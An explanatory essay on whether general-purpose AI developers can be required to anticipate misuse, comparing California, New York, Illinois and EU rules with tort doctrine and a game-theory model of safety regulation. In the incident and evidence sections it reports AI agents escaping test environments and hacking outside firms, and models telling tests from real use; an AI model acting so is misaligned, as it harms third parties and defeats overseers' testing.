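# Can developers of general-purpose AI be required to anticipate misuse? A comparison with risk assessment in cars, drugs and aviation

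## What does it mean to anticipate misuse?

A general-purpose AI model can carry out many kinds of task, and other companies can build it into their own products. One model can summarise a contract, write software, plan a holiday and explain chemistry. Its developer does not choose among these uses and cannot list them all, so it cannot list every way people might abuse them. Opponents of AI regulation have used this to object to laws that would require developers to assess severe risks and report on them. Makers of cars, drugs and aircraft already have similar duties, although they cannot list every misuse or failure of their products either. Arguments about AI law often treat foreseeing, assessing, preventing and reporting as a single demand, so comparing the industries requires defining these terms first.

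### Why the developer does not fix the use

The generality comes from the way developers build these models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio over weeks or months, and the model acquires broad knowledge that is not specific to one task. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or by training it further on a narrow dataset such as radiological images. The next stage combines the model with other components to make a working system. The report gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software.

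Different companies can handle different stages. A shop's customer-service chatbot may run on a model the shop had no part in training, and the model's developer may know little about the shop. Some developers also let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Other people can then retrain the model or run it on their own machines.

Lawmakers have written this openness into their definitions. The EU's AI Act describes a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and that others can integrate into many downstream systems (European Commission, *Article 3*). California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 (SB 53) uses the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted in many ways (text reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

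For most products, the maker's instructions determine what counts as misuse. A toaster is sold for toasting bread, so using it for anything else is misuse. The AI Act similarly bases an AI system's intended purpose on the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A general-purpose model rarely has so narrow a purpose, but its developer can still state what the model is for and forbid certain uses. SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish both the intended uses and any general restrictions. Misuse of a general-purpose model can therefore be judged against what its developer has stated, though much less precisely than misuse of a toaster.

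### Misuse, malfunction, hazard and risk

Misuse is any use of a product that its maker did not intend, whatever the user's motive. Someone who stands on the very top of a ladder to reach a gutter misuses it carelessly, and a burglar who leans it against an upstairs window misuses it maliciously. If a rung snaps under a person of normal weight who is using the ladder as intended, the ladder has malfunctioned.

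A hazard is a possible source of harm. The ladder has at least two, since people can fall from it and its metal conducts electricity. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, which is also how the AI Act defines the word. A maker who considered only likelihood would guard against slips from the bottom rung, which are common but usually cause no more than a bruise, and ignore contact with overhead power lines, which is rare but can kill.

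Risk assessment means identifying hazards, estimating how likely and how severe the harms are, and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A ladder maker might add rubber feet and a warning label, or switch to fibreglass rails, but some people will still fall. The risk that remains after these safeguards is called residual risk, and the maker could not eliminate the risk of falling without making the ladder much less useful.

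A careful ladder maker expects some people to stand on the top step even if the label warns against it. The usual term for this is reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the AI Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". In other industries, courts and regulators have long had to decide how broadly to interpret "reasonably".

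The same words fit AI. A person who uses a model to help break into a company's network is misusing it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish such malicious use from malfunctions, which include unreliable answers and loss of control, where a system acts outside anyone's direction. The best-known AI incident of 2026 was a malfunction in this sense. In July an OpenAI agent, a model set up to pursue goals with software tools, escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) recounts. No outside user had told it to. The incident is evidence about how well a developer controls its own system during testing, and only indirectly about how well a developer can anticipate what customers will do. Misuse and malfunction keep coming up together because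 the same statutes cover both. In SB 53, for example, California's legislature wrote that it was concerned about "both malicious uses and malfunctions".

Statutes also use different terms for the gravest harms. SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk", with a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion, in a single incident. An earlier California bill used "critical harm". The AI Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale risk that comes with the most capable general-purpose models, while Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for broader effects such as disruption of the labour market. "Severe risk" here covers all the harms that these statutes name.

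### Four different duties

A law might place any of four duties on a maker. They differ most clearly in what would count as breaking them.

| Duty | What a ladder maker would have to do | When the maker is in breach |
|---|---|---|
| Foresee every misuse | List every wrong use that anyone might find for the ladder | Somebody finds a use that is missing from the list |
| Assess named severe risks | Study falls from height and contact with power lines | The maker skips the study or does it carelessly |
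| Prevent harm | Redesign the ladder, add safeguards or keep it off the market | The maker sells a ladder that is unreasonably dangerous |
| Report | Hand over the results of the study and notify serious accidents | The maker hides or misstates results or accidents |

New York's lawmakers separated two of these duties when they amended the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026. The version Governor Kathy Hochul first signed, in December 2025, imposed a duty to prevent harm by prohibiting large developers from deploying a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amendment removed that prohibition, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Cooley. Large developers must still publish summaries of their risk assessments and report serious incidents.

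The boundaries are less clear in SB 53. It contains no general ban on risky releases, but it requires a large developer to write a safety framework describing how it reduces catastrophic risks, and to comply with that framework. A developer that promises a safeguard and leaves it out breaks the law, even though the statute does not mention that safeguard. SB 53 therefore indirectly requires developers to prevent harm, on terms they largely set themselves.

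A company may have to report what it found when it tested a model, and it may have to notify the authorities when something has gone wrong. Test findings depend on how well the company looked for problems beforehand, but it can report an accident without having foreseen it, as long as it has a way of noticing that the accident has happened.

### Duties before release and liability after harm

Lawyers call duties to assess a product and disclose the results *ex ante* because they apply before anyone is hurt. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the European law as requiring providers to anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse and apply safeguards that reflect the state of the art. The authorities can enforce an *ex ante* rule even if no one has been harmed. When SB 53 became law, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) pointed to its civil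 penalty for noncompliance, which the state's Attorney General enforces. Cooley puts the penalty at no more than $1 million per violation.

Liability applies after something goes wrong. An injured person or a public official sues, and a court decides whether the company must pay or change its practices, even if no statute required it to run a particular test. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. According to the Associated Press, he alleges that the company created a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, and he wants a judge to order changes and make it give up profits from the practices at issue. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes Bonta making the comparison with older industries: "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple".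 OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The state has not yet proved its allegations.

The two kinds of law overlap slightly, since Bonta's suit addresses past conduct but also asks for a court order about future conduct. Lawmakers have mostly treated them separately. After a panel of experts advised California on frontier AI in 2025, *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, criticized the panel for giving liability no substantive consideration.

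### How the dispute developed

The American argument developed around SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), it would have required developers of large models to be able to switch their models off and to submit safety plans to the Attorney General, who could hold them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. The official digest on the legislation tracker LegiPlex also lists a yearly independent audit, and describes the bill's concern as the risk that a model would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

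Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored whether people deployed them in high-risk settings. He also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Newsom then turned to experts, and a state working group that included Bommasani and Singer delivered *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani and Singer, 2025) in June 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, traces SB 53 to an approach the group had outlined, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check the claims. Newsom signed SB 53, also Wiener's bill, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier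 developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* calls the law a compromise that settled for transparency instead of regulatory control.

Europe had moved a little earlier, when the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025). For models with systemic risk, the obligations go beyond disclosure. *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI*, a guide from New Zealand's innovation agency, Callaghan Innovation, lists duties to test these models adversarially, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

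Other American states followed California's model. New York's amended RAISE Act of 27 March 2026 copied SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and dropped an audit requirement that was in the original version. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, does require audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Dougherty (2026) reported from the signing that lawmakers estimated the three states together make up about 40% of the American AI market.

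In the autumn of 2026 California moved back towards the stricter approach. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had by then broken out of test environments and attacked outside organisations, and in September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new recommendations. Some of what he asked for, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models, had been in the bill he vetoed two years before. He had also signed two laws that year to register AI auditors and set standards for them, though CalMatters notes that neither requires a company to use one. The recommendations he released on 18 November would require independent testing and let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They are proposals for legislation, and lawmakers can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, according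 to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

The evidence about misuse is changing as these laws are made. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. AI companies' security analyses also indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyber operations. Yet testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Singer, Bateman and colleagues say lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed.

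The law is also unsettled. Cooley noted that the White House was urging Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws. Unless Congress or the courts intervene, New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois act's disclosure and whistleblower provisions take effect the same day. Its framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

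## How strong is the argument that no developer can foresee every misuse?

The case against asking developers to foresee misuse took its present form in 2024, while California's legislators were amending SB 1047. A trade group, university researchers and well-known programmers made the case, but their objections differed. Together they made five claims, and a reader can accept some without accepting the others.

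### The case as its holders made it

Nobody can list every misuse of a general-purpose model, because its uses are open-ended. The technology trade group Chamber of Progress, in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, complained that the bill covered harm by any user of any app built on a developer's model. Developers would have to "imagine every conceivable negative outcome", which the group called "an impossible task". *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, argues that nobody can estimate the likelihood or severity of many harms, because developers do not know why their language models produce particular outputs and customers use the models in their own ways. This condition, in which neither the outcomes nor their probabilities are well understood, is known as Knightian uncertainty.

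Harm also depends on facts that the developer cannot see. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in March 2024 in their newsletter AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology). A phishing email might tell an employee that a deadline is close and that she should open an attachment. The text is harmless and the danger is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails in general. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask questions that any biologist might ask. Even a model that never wrote a falsehood could help a propagandist by summarising true news stories, to which he would add misleading context.

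Other people can change a model after its release, especially if the developer has published the weights. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, quoted a clause that required some developers to protect against "unsafe post-training modifications", including those made by sophisticated attackers. He objected that leading researchers do not agree on how to do that. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted by the Chamber of Progress, warned that open-source developers would take on "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training".

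Besides, the person who does the harm is the user. Dean Ball, then a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, imagined a skilled hacker with poor English who wants to break into a wastewater plant. The hacker writes all the malicious code himself and asks a chatbot only for a professional-sounding email written as if from the plant's IT director. Ball compared blaming the developer to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of Answer.AI and fast.ai, similarly wrote that the creator of a model cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it for harm, any more than the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor can (quoted in Willison, 2024).

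Finally, a duty that nobody can meet would drive useful models off the market. Howard expected that only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would still build general-purpose tools. Ng feared that a developer might take precautions that seemed reasonable today, only for a prosecutor to persuade a jury years later, after opinions about AI had shifted, that they were not. He predicted that some developers would not release their most advanced work.

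The Chamber of Progress also opposed SB 53, the milder bill that followed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the group among the bill's opponents in 2025.

### From "not every" to "none"

No developer can foresee every misuse, but it does not follow that developers cannot foresee severe misuse. A single unforeseen misuse is enough to make the first claim true, and the severe kinds may not be among those that developers fail to foresee. Ladder makers, for example, cannot predict everything people will do with ladders, but they know about the dangers of falls and power lines.

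People can foresee a kind of misuse without foreseeing any particular instance of it, as the critics' own examples show. Ball could not have said who would attack which plant, or when, but he described the method in detail and published it in a newspaper. Narayanan and Kapoor named phishing, bioterrorism and disinformation. Risk assessment in general deals with kinds, and SB 1047 mostly did too. According to a June summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the bill's "critical harms" included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. A tester can check whether a model would help cause either kind of harm without knowing who might attempt it.

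AEI's point is correct, but it concerns only unknown risks. In its post, AEI accepts that existing European and American risk processes make developers deal with harms that are known or that someone could anticipate, and criticizes those processes for going no further. AEI also does not conclude that developers should be left alone. It argues that when nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, someone has to weigh the worst outcome of releasing a technology against the benefits lost by withholding it, and that at some point "waiting and learning" stops being prudent. This argument supports a different kind of decision, and in some cases a stricter one.

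This reasoning shows only that a requirement to anticipate misuse need not be impossible to meet. How well developers can assess the severe kinds of misuse is an empirical question that depends on the quality of their tests. A lawmaker can also make the requirement impossible again by adding an open-ended category to the list of harms or by demanding certainty about each harm listed.

### What the developer can see and control

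The argument from context is strongest against preventing misuse by training models to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a refusal rule has to rely on the wording of a request, and that the wording of a phishing email provides little evidence of misuse. They make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. They also consider it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, although this stops some consensual uses, because users lose far less than they would if models refused to write any emails. A short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, builds on cases like these to argue that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product around it or where people use it, and that each needs a separate decision.

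A developer that runs its model on its own servers can also examine many requests together. For example, an analyst can compare hundreds of queries from one account with a disinformation campaign that has since appeared online. Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the best-known sceptics of prevention, consider this kind of detection after the event much easier than building safety into the model. They would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, for much the same reasons that they doubt prevention.

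They also see a use for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. They say it cannot settle whether someone could misuse the model, because "the answer is always yes", but it can give early warning of what attackers can newly do. They want outsiders to run it, because a developer that builds the best hacking tool it can from its own model may find that the tool works and that it cannot stop others from building the same thing. The developer would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model people could use for attacks, so it is better for the company "to not find out in the first place". If that is right, voluntary assessment will tend to miss the most serious findings, which is a reason for some legal duty to look for them.

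Part of their case rested on what models could do in early 2024. They argued that information about pathogens was already online and that the hard part of a biological attack was the laboratory work. The second *International AI Safety Report* recorded that, by 2025, several companies could no longer rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control the model or see what users do with it. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), removing the safeguards from the leading open models of the time took under $2.50 and 45 minutes' work. But a developer knows this before it publishes. Although it cannot predict every modification, it can expect someone to remove the safeguards, and can test the model without them before deciding whether to release it.

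The Ford comparison is strongest when the product adds little to the crime. A Mustang hardly changes a bank robber's chance of success, and Ball's hacker could have asked a friend to correct his English. The comparison is weaker when the tool does something the criminal could not have done without it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest measuring this as marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. In earlier work with co-authors, they found that marginal risk was low for open models that search software for vulnerabilities, and substantial for open models that make intimate images of people without their consent. The comparison is also about who should answer for a crime, and tort law does not always excuse the maker. A company can have a duty to study how criminals might use its product even if it does not share the blame for what they do.

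### What SB 1047 required

The bill's standard changed several times between its introduction and its passage, so whether it required the impossible depends partly on which version a critic was reading.

| Version of SB 1047 (2024) | Standard | What the developer had to show or do |
|---|---|---|
| Early text | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" | That the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one |
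| Amended text before June | "Reasonable assurance" | The same, in order to qualify for an exemption |
| June | "Reasonable assurance" | That it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| As passed, after the August amendments | "Reasonable care" | Take care to prevent such risks |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the earliest of these standards, under which a developer made what the bill called a "positive safety determination". In April the California Legislature (2024) renamed this a "limited duty exemption" and made seeking it optional. A developer that could rule out hazardous capabilities was exempt from most of the bill's requirements. Other developers had to take precautions, such as being able to shut the model down. In a further amendment, the Legislature replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance".

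The Chamber of Progress attacked this amended wording, telling readers that anyone developing a covered model must affirm that the model "does not have a hazardous capability". It left out the words "reasonable assurance" and presented a condition for an exemption as a duty on every developer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a supporter's account of the later changes, accused people of willfully misrepresenting the clause. He thought the clause had worked well because the developer of a model clearly behind the frontier only had to say so. The Assembly committee's amendments removed the exemption in June.

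Brookings found the same exaggeration in other critics, who wrote that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech called that degree of confidence "virtually impossible", and Brookings agrees. But when the Caltech letter came out, the bill stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

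Claims about prison matched the bill's text less closely. The start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Early versions of the bill did require developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury in California means wilfully stating something one knows to be false, so an honest but wrong prediction about a model would not qualify. Brookings reports a more careful concern, that an ambitious prosecutor could have used the threat of a perjury charge against companies. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty, according to the Los Angeles Times.

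Several critics also misjudged who would have to comply. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li worried that "budding coders" would have to predict every use of their models, but the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and, in later versions, expensive modifications of them. A programmer adapting an existing model for a few thousand dollars would not have had that duty.

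### Where the critics were right

The early standard was bad because it required developers to exclude a possibility, which is much harder than estimating a risk, even if they only had to exclude it "reasonably". A developer had to rule out that its model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, and had to do so before training began, when there was no model to test. The June version kept part of this problem. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer had to write its safety protocol before initial training, and the protocol had to identify tests that would be "sufficient" to provide reasonable assurance. Brookings, which defends the bill against most of its critics, concedes that the full capabilities of these models are difficult to bring out and that methods for doing so were still developing. Ng had a point when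 he asked how a team was supposed to know what would satisfy the law.

The list of critical harms was also open-ended. Its final item, after weapons and cyberattacks, covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity. That limit excluded trivial misuse but didn't specify what kind of harm to look for. The Chamber of Progress overstated the duty when it spoke of every conceivable outcome, though this clause came uncomfortably close to requiring developers to anticipate all of the gravest ones.

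Askonas's fear about retraining had some basis in the drafting. Brookings acknowledges that under the version of 16 May, someone could alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over liability for it. Under the June version, anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 computing operations to fine-tune a model became the developer of a new covered model. Below that limit, the original developer still had to put reasonable safeguards in place against critical harm from the altered copies, which is hard to do for copies on other people's computers.

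The shutdown requirement was confusing too. Li argued that it would kill open-source AI, because a developer cannot switch off a model that strangers have downloaded. The Assembly committee assured open-source developers that it applied only to models under the developer's own control. But the June definition included that limit only for derivatives, not for "a covered model" itself. The legislature extended the limit to covered models in its final amendments. It also narrowed the bill's wording on causation. In June, a developer had to guard against "causing or enabling" a critical harm, which could plausibly have included helping with the email in Ball's example. The blog Inside Global Tech uses the phrase "materially enable" to describe the bill that passed. That wording makes it much easier to argue that correcting a hacker's English does not count.

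Ng's worry about juries is harder to settle. Brookings answers that reasonable care has centuries of precedent and that AI developers already owe it under tort law, so the bill mostly clarified an existing duty. But a developer can't learn from that precedent how many weeks of testing are enough. The August amendments may have made the problem worse for the few companies that would reach court. At Anthropic's request, legislators allowed the Attorney General to sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened. A jury would then have judged a developer's precautions after a disaster, when almost any omission looks careless.

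The bill's effect on open release was still a real drawback. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, from the bill's sponsors, says that developers could publish any model once they had tested it and reasonably determined that it lacked certain highly hazardous capabilities. If a model did have them, a jury could well have found that publishing it was careless. Critics who value open models are entitled to object to where the bill drew the line, but that is a different objection from claiming that nobody could comply.

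### Regulating applications instead

Ng and Howard both proposed regulating what people do with AI rather than the technology itself. Howard suggested concentrating on high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Ng wanted to outlaw deepfake pornography made without consent. This approach is appealing because companies that apply AI to a particular task usually have the context that the developer lacks. A company that sells software to summarise doctors' notes, for example, knows who will read the summaries and what a mistake could do to a patient.

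The proposal has a gap for severe misuse, because a person can plan an attack with a general chatbot or downloaded weights without going through a hospital, a software company or any other business that builds on the model. The attack itself is already a crime, which leaves defence at the target, such as the email scanners and lists of blocked sites that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend against phishing. They admit that such defences impose "a great cost on the rest of society", and they think developers morally ought to bear some of it.

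Where application companies do exist, another problem arises because a rule for one firm changes what its suppliers do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, models this effect mathematically. A regulator first announces minimum levels of safety. A general-purpose developer then invests in its AI model's performance and safety, and a downstream specialist sees the result and adds its own investment. The finished product earns more revenue the better it performs and the safer it is. The two firms share this revenue, and each tries to maximise its share minus its own costs.

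In an earlier version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues reduced the game to safety alone:

Developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here β₀ is the level of safety the developer reaches, and β₁ is the safety level of the finished product. The developer's share of the revenue is δ, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the costs. Because the costs grow with the square of the investment, each equal increase in investment costs more than the one before. The table shows the outcomes when r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally.

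| Rule | Developer's safety | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the developer gains nothing by cutting its investment. If it invested nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125. Under a minimum safety level of 0.49, the specialist must reach 0.49 wherever it starts, so the developer can invest nothing and let the specialist make up the difference. The specialist accepts this because it still earns slightly more than it would by leaving the market. The product ends up a little less safe than it would be without regulation, and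 nearly all the profit goes to the developer. By the same formulas, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by up to a quarter.

If both firms face minimums, each can invest more, knowing that the other must too. A private promise would not have the same effect, since the specialist acts last and would profit from breaking it.

Laufer and colleagues prove that the backfiring extends beyond this numerical example. In their full model, with costs of this quadratic form, in every game where both firms would have invested in safety and performance anyway, some weak rule for the specialist alone lowers safety. The backfiring also persisted in simulations where the firms bargained over the revenue split after learning of the rule. A rule is weak if the minimum it sets is no higher than the level the firms would have reached unregulated. A stricter rule for the specialist does not backfire,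 although one that is strict enough makes the specialist give up the product. The result is therefore an argument against substituting weak rules on applications for rules on developers, but it leaves a good deal of room for strict rules on applications.

The model simplifies heavily. It treats safety as a single number that a regulator can measure, it assumes that firms always comply or leave the market, and its proofs cover one developer and one specialist with no competitors. It also assumes that the specialist can only add to the safety it receives, but fine-tuning sometimes damages an AI model's safeguards. The proofs show that some rules can backfire, but not how common or damaging such rules would be among real laws. Laufer himself writes, in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, that the model does not measure any existing law or establish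 whether policymakers should choose audits, liability or taxes.

The economic model also leaves out criminals, who matter for the harms SB 1047 named. A weak downstream rule can backfire only if firms already invest in safety voluntarily, which they do in the economic model because safer products earn more. A hospital will pay more for accurate summaries, but it has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same underlying AI model to attack a water system. If the market pays for almost none of that protection, a weak downstream rule has little existing investment to displace. For severe misuse, the stronger objection to regulating only applications is therefore that an attacker can use the AI model directly, without going through an application.

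## When does the law treat misuse as foreseeable?

The final version of SB 1047 required "reasonable care", a standard courts have long applied to accidents. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Product liability lets an injured person sue over a defect in the product itself. Neither kind of claim requires a maker to predict every misuse, but foreseeability matters in both because it would be unfair to hold a maker responsible for a danger no careful person would have expected.

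### The kind of harm and the exact accident

A defendant can be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm even if it comes about in a surprising way. In 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys took a lamp inside to explore, and it fell down the hole. The paraffin vapour exploded and badly burned one of them. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords held the Post Office liable because a careful person would have expected an unattended lamp to burn a child, even though nobody would have predicted an explosion. American courts generally apply the same rule.

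The kind of harm has to be foreseeable. In the *Wagon Mound* case (1961), a ship's crew spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and welding at a nearby wharf set it alight. The Privy Council accepted that the ship's charterer should have expected the oil to foul the wharf, but found that it could not reasonably have expected the oil to burn on water. The charterer therefore did not have to pay for the fire damage.

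Whether a harm counts as foreseeable therefore depends a good deal on how the court describes it. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover fell into a vat of hot liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a man standing nearby. The English Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, although both burn people. Plaintiffs tend to describe a harm broadly and defendants narrowly. If a hacker used a model to write the forged email to the wastewater plant, the plaintiff would call it an attack on a utility, and the developer would call it a trick played on one particular IT director. *Hughes* favours the broader description, but the description can't be as broad as "someone will do harm", because then every harm would be foreseeable.

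### Uses the maker did not intend

Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision pushed the steering column into his head. He claimed that the car's design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash. General Motors answered that it had no duty to design for collisions because they were not part of a car's intended purpose. Another federal appeals court had accepted that argument two years earlier in *Evans v. General Motors*, but the Eighth Circuit rejected it in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968). The judges reasoned that although cars are not made to crash, crashes are a "frequent and inevitable contingency of normal automobile use". They required reasonable care in design, not a crash-proof car, and sent the case back for trial. Other courts later adopted this view.

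After *Larsen*, a maker could not avoid responsibility just by defining its product's purpose narrowly. The case is less useful for questions about malicious misuse, because most collisions are accidents and General Motors had plenty of data about them.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, set out a general test for defective design in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A plaintiff has to show that the product posed foreseeable risks, that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided them, and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". For example, a ladder's narrow feet may be a defect if slightly wider ones would have prevented many falls from the top step, even though the label forbids standing there. The Restatement is not itself law, but many courts follow it. Its comments on this test, which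 address the argument that AI developers make, do not require sellers to guard against "every conceivable mode of use and abuse", but they treat sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed.

For a general-purpose model, the alternative design might be the same model with a filter on dangerous requests. A plaintiff would have to show that the filter would have prevented the injury without making the model much less useful to everyone else. Courts may not reach that question. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists several unsettled issues, including whether a chatbot is a product or a service and whether courts can apply the design test to language models at all. California, where many of the suits are pending, has its own version of the test. Once a plaintiff there shows that a design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that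 the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

### When somebody else commits the crime

A company can foresee a crime without being legally responsible for it. People generally have no duty to stop strangers from hurting one another. Even where a duty exists, a court may find that the crime was a superseding cause, meaning an intervening act so far outside the risks the defendant created that only the criminal should be held liable.

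That defence fails when the chance of the crime made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court in Washington held a landlord responsible after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway. The landlord knew about earlier crimes in the building and had let its security decline.

After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey sued fertiliser companies, arguing that the companies could have made their products harder to turn into explosives. The Third Circuit rejected the claim in 1999, finding that the companies had no duty to guard against such a crime and that the bombers' own acts broke the chain of causation. This may be the closest older case to one involving a terrorist who used a chatbot, and it favours the developer.

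The bombing case also shows that what counts as foreseeable changes with experience. The judges thought the bombing was too unusual for the companies to have expected it. Leading AI developers would find it harder to argue that they couldn't have expected an attack, because they test whether their models can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks and publish the results. They could still argue that the model gave the attacker little extra help or that they owed the victim no duty.

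A company's legal position changes again when it knows about a particular person. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. The duty came from the relationship between therapist and patient. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot company has any comparable relationship with its users, and several families are now asking them to decide.

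### Weighing precautions against unknown risks

Foreseeing a danger does not oblige anyone to prevent it at any price. Judge Learned Hand expressed the balance as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while nobody was aboard. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

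Suppose a developer could run a filter that always stops people from using its model to attack water systems. The filter costs $2 million a year, and an attack would do $5 billion of damage. These figures are invented.

| Yearly probability of an attack without the filter | Expected loss per year | Does reasonable care require the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $50 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 million | Yes |
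| 1 in 2,500 | $2 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 | No |
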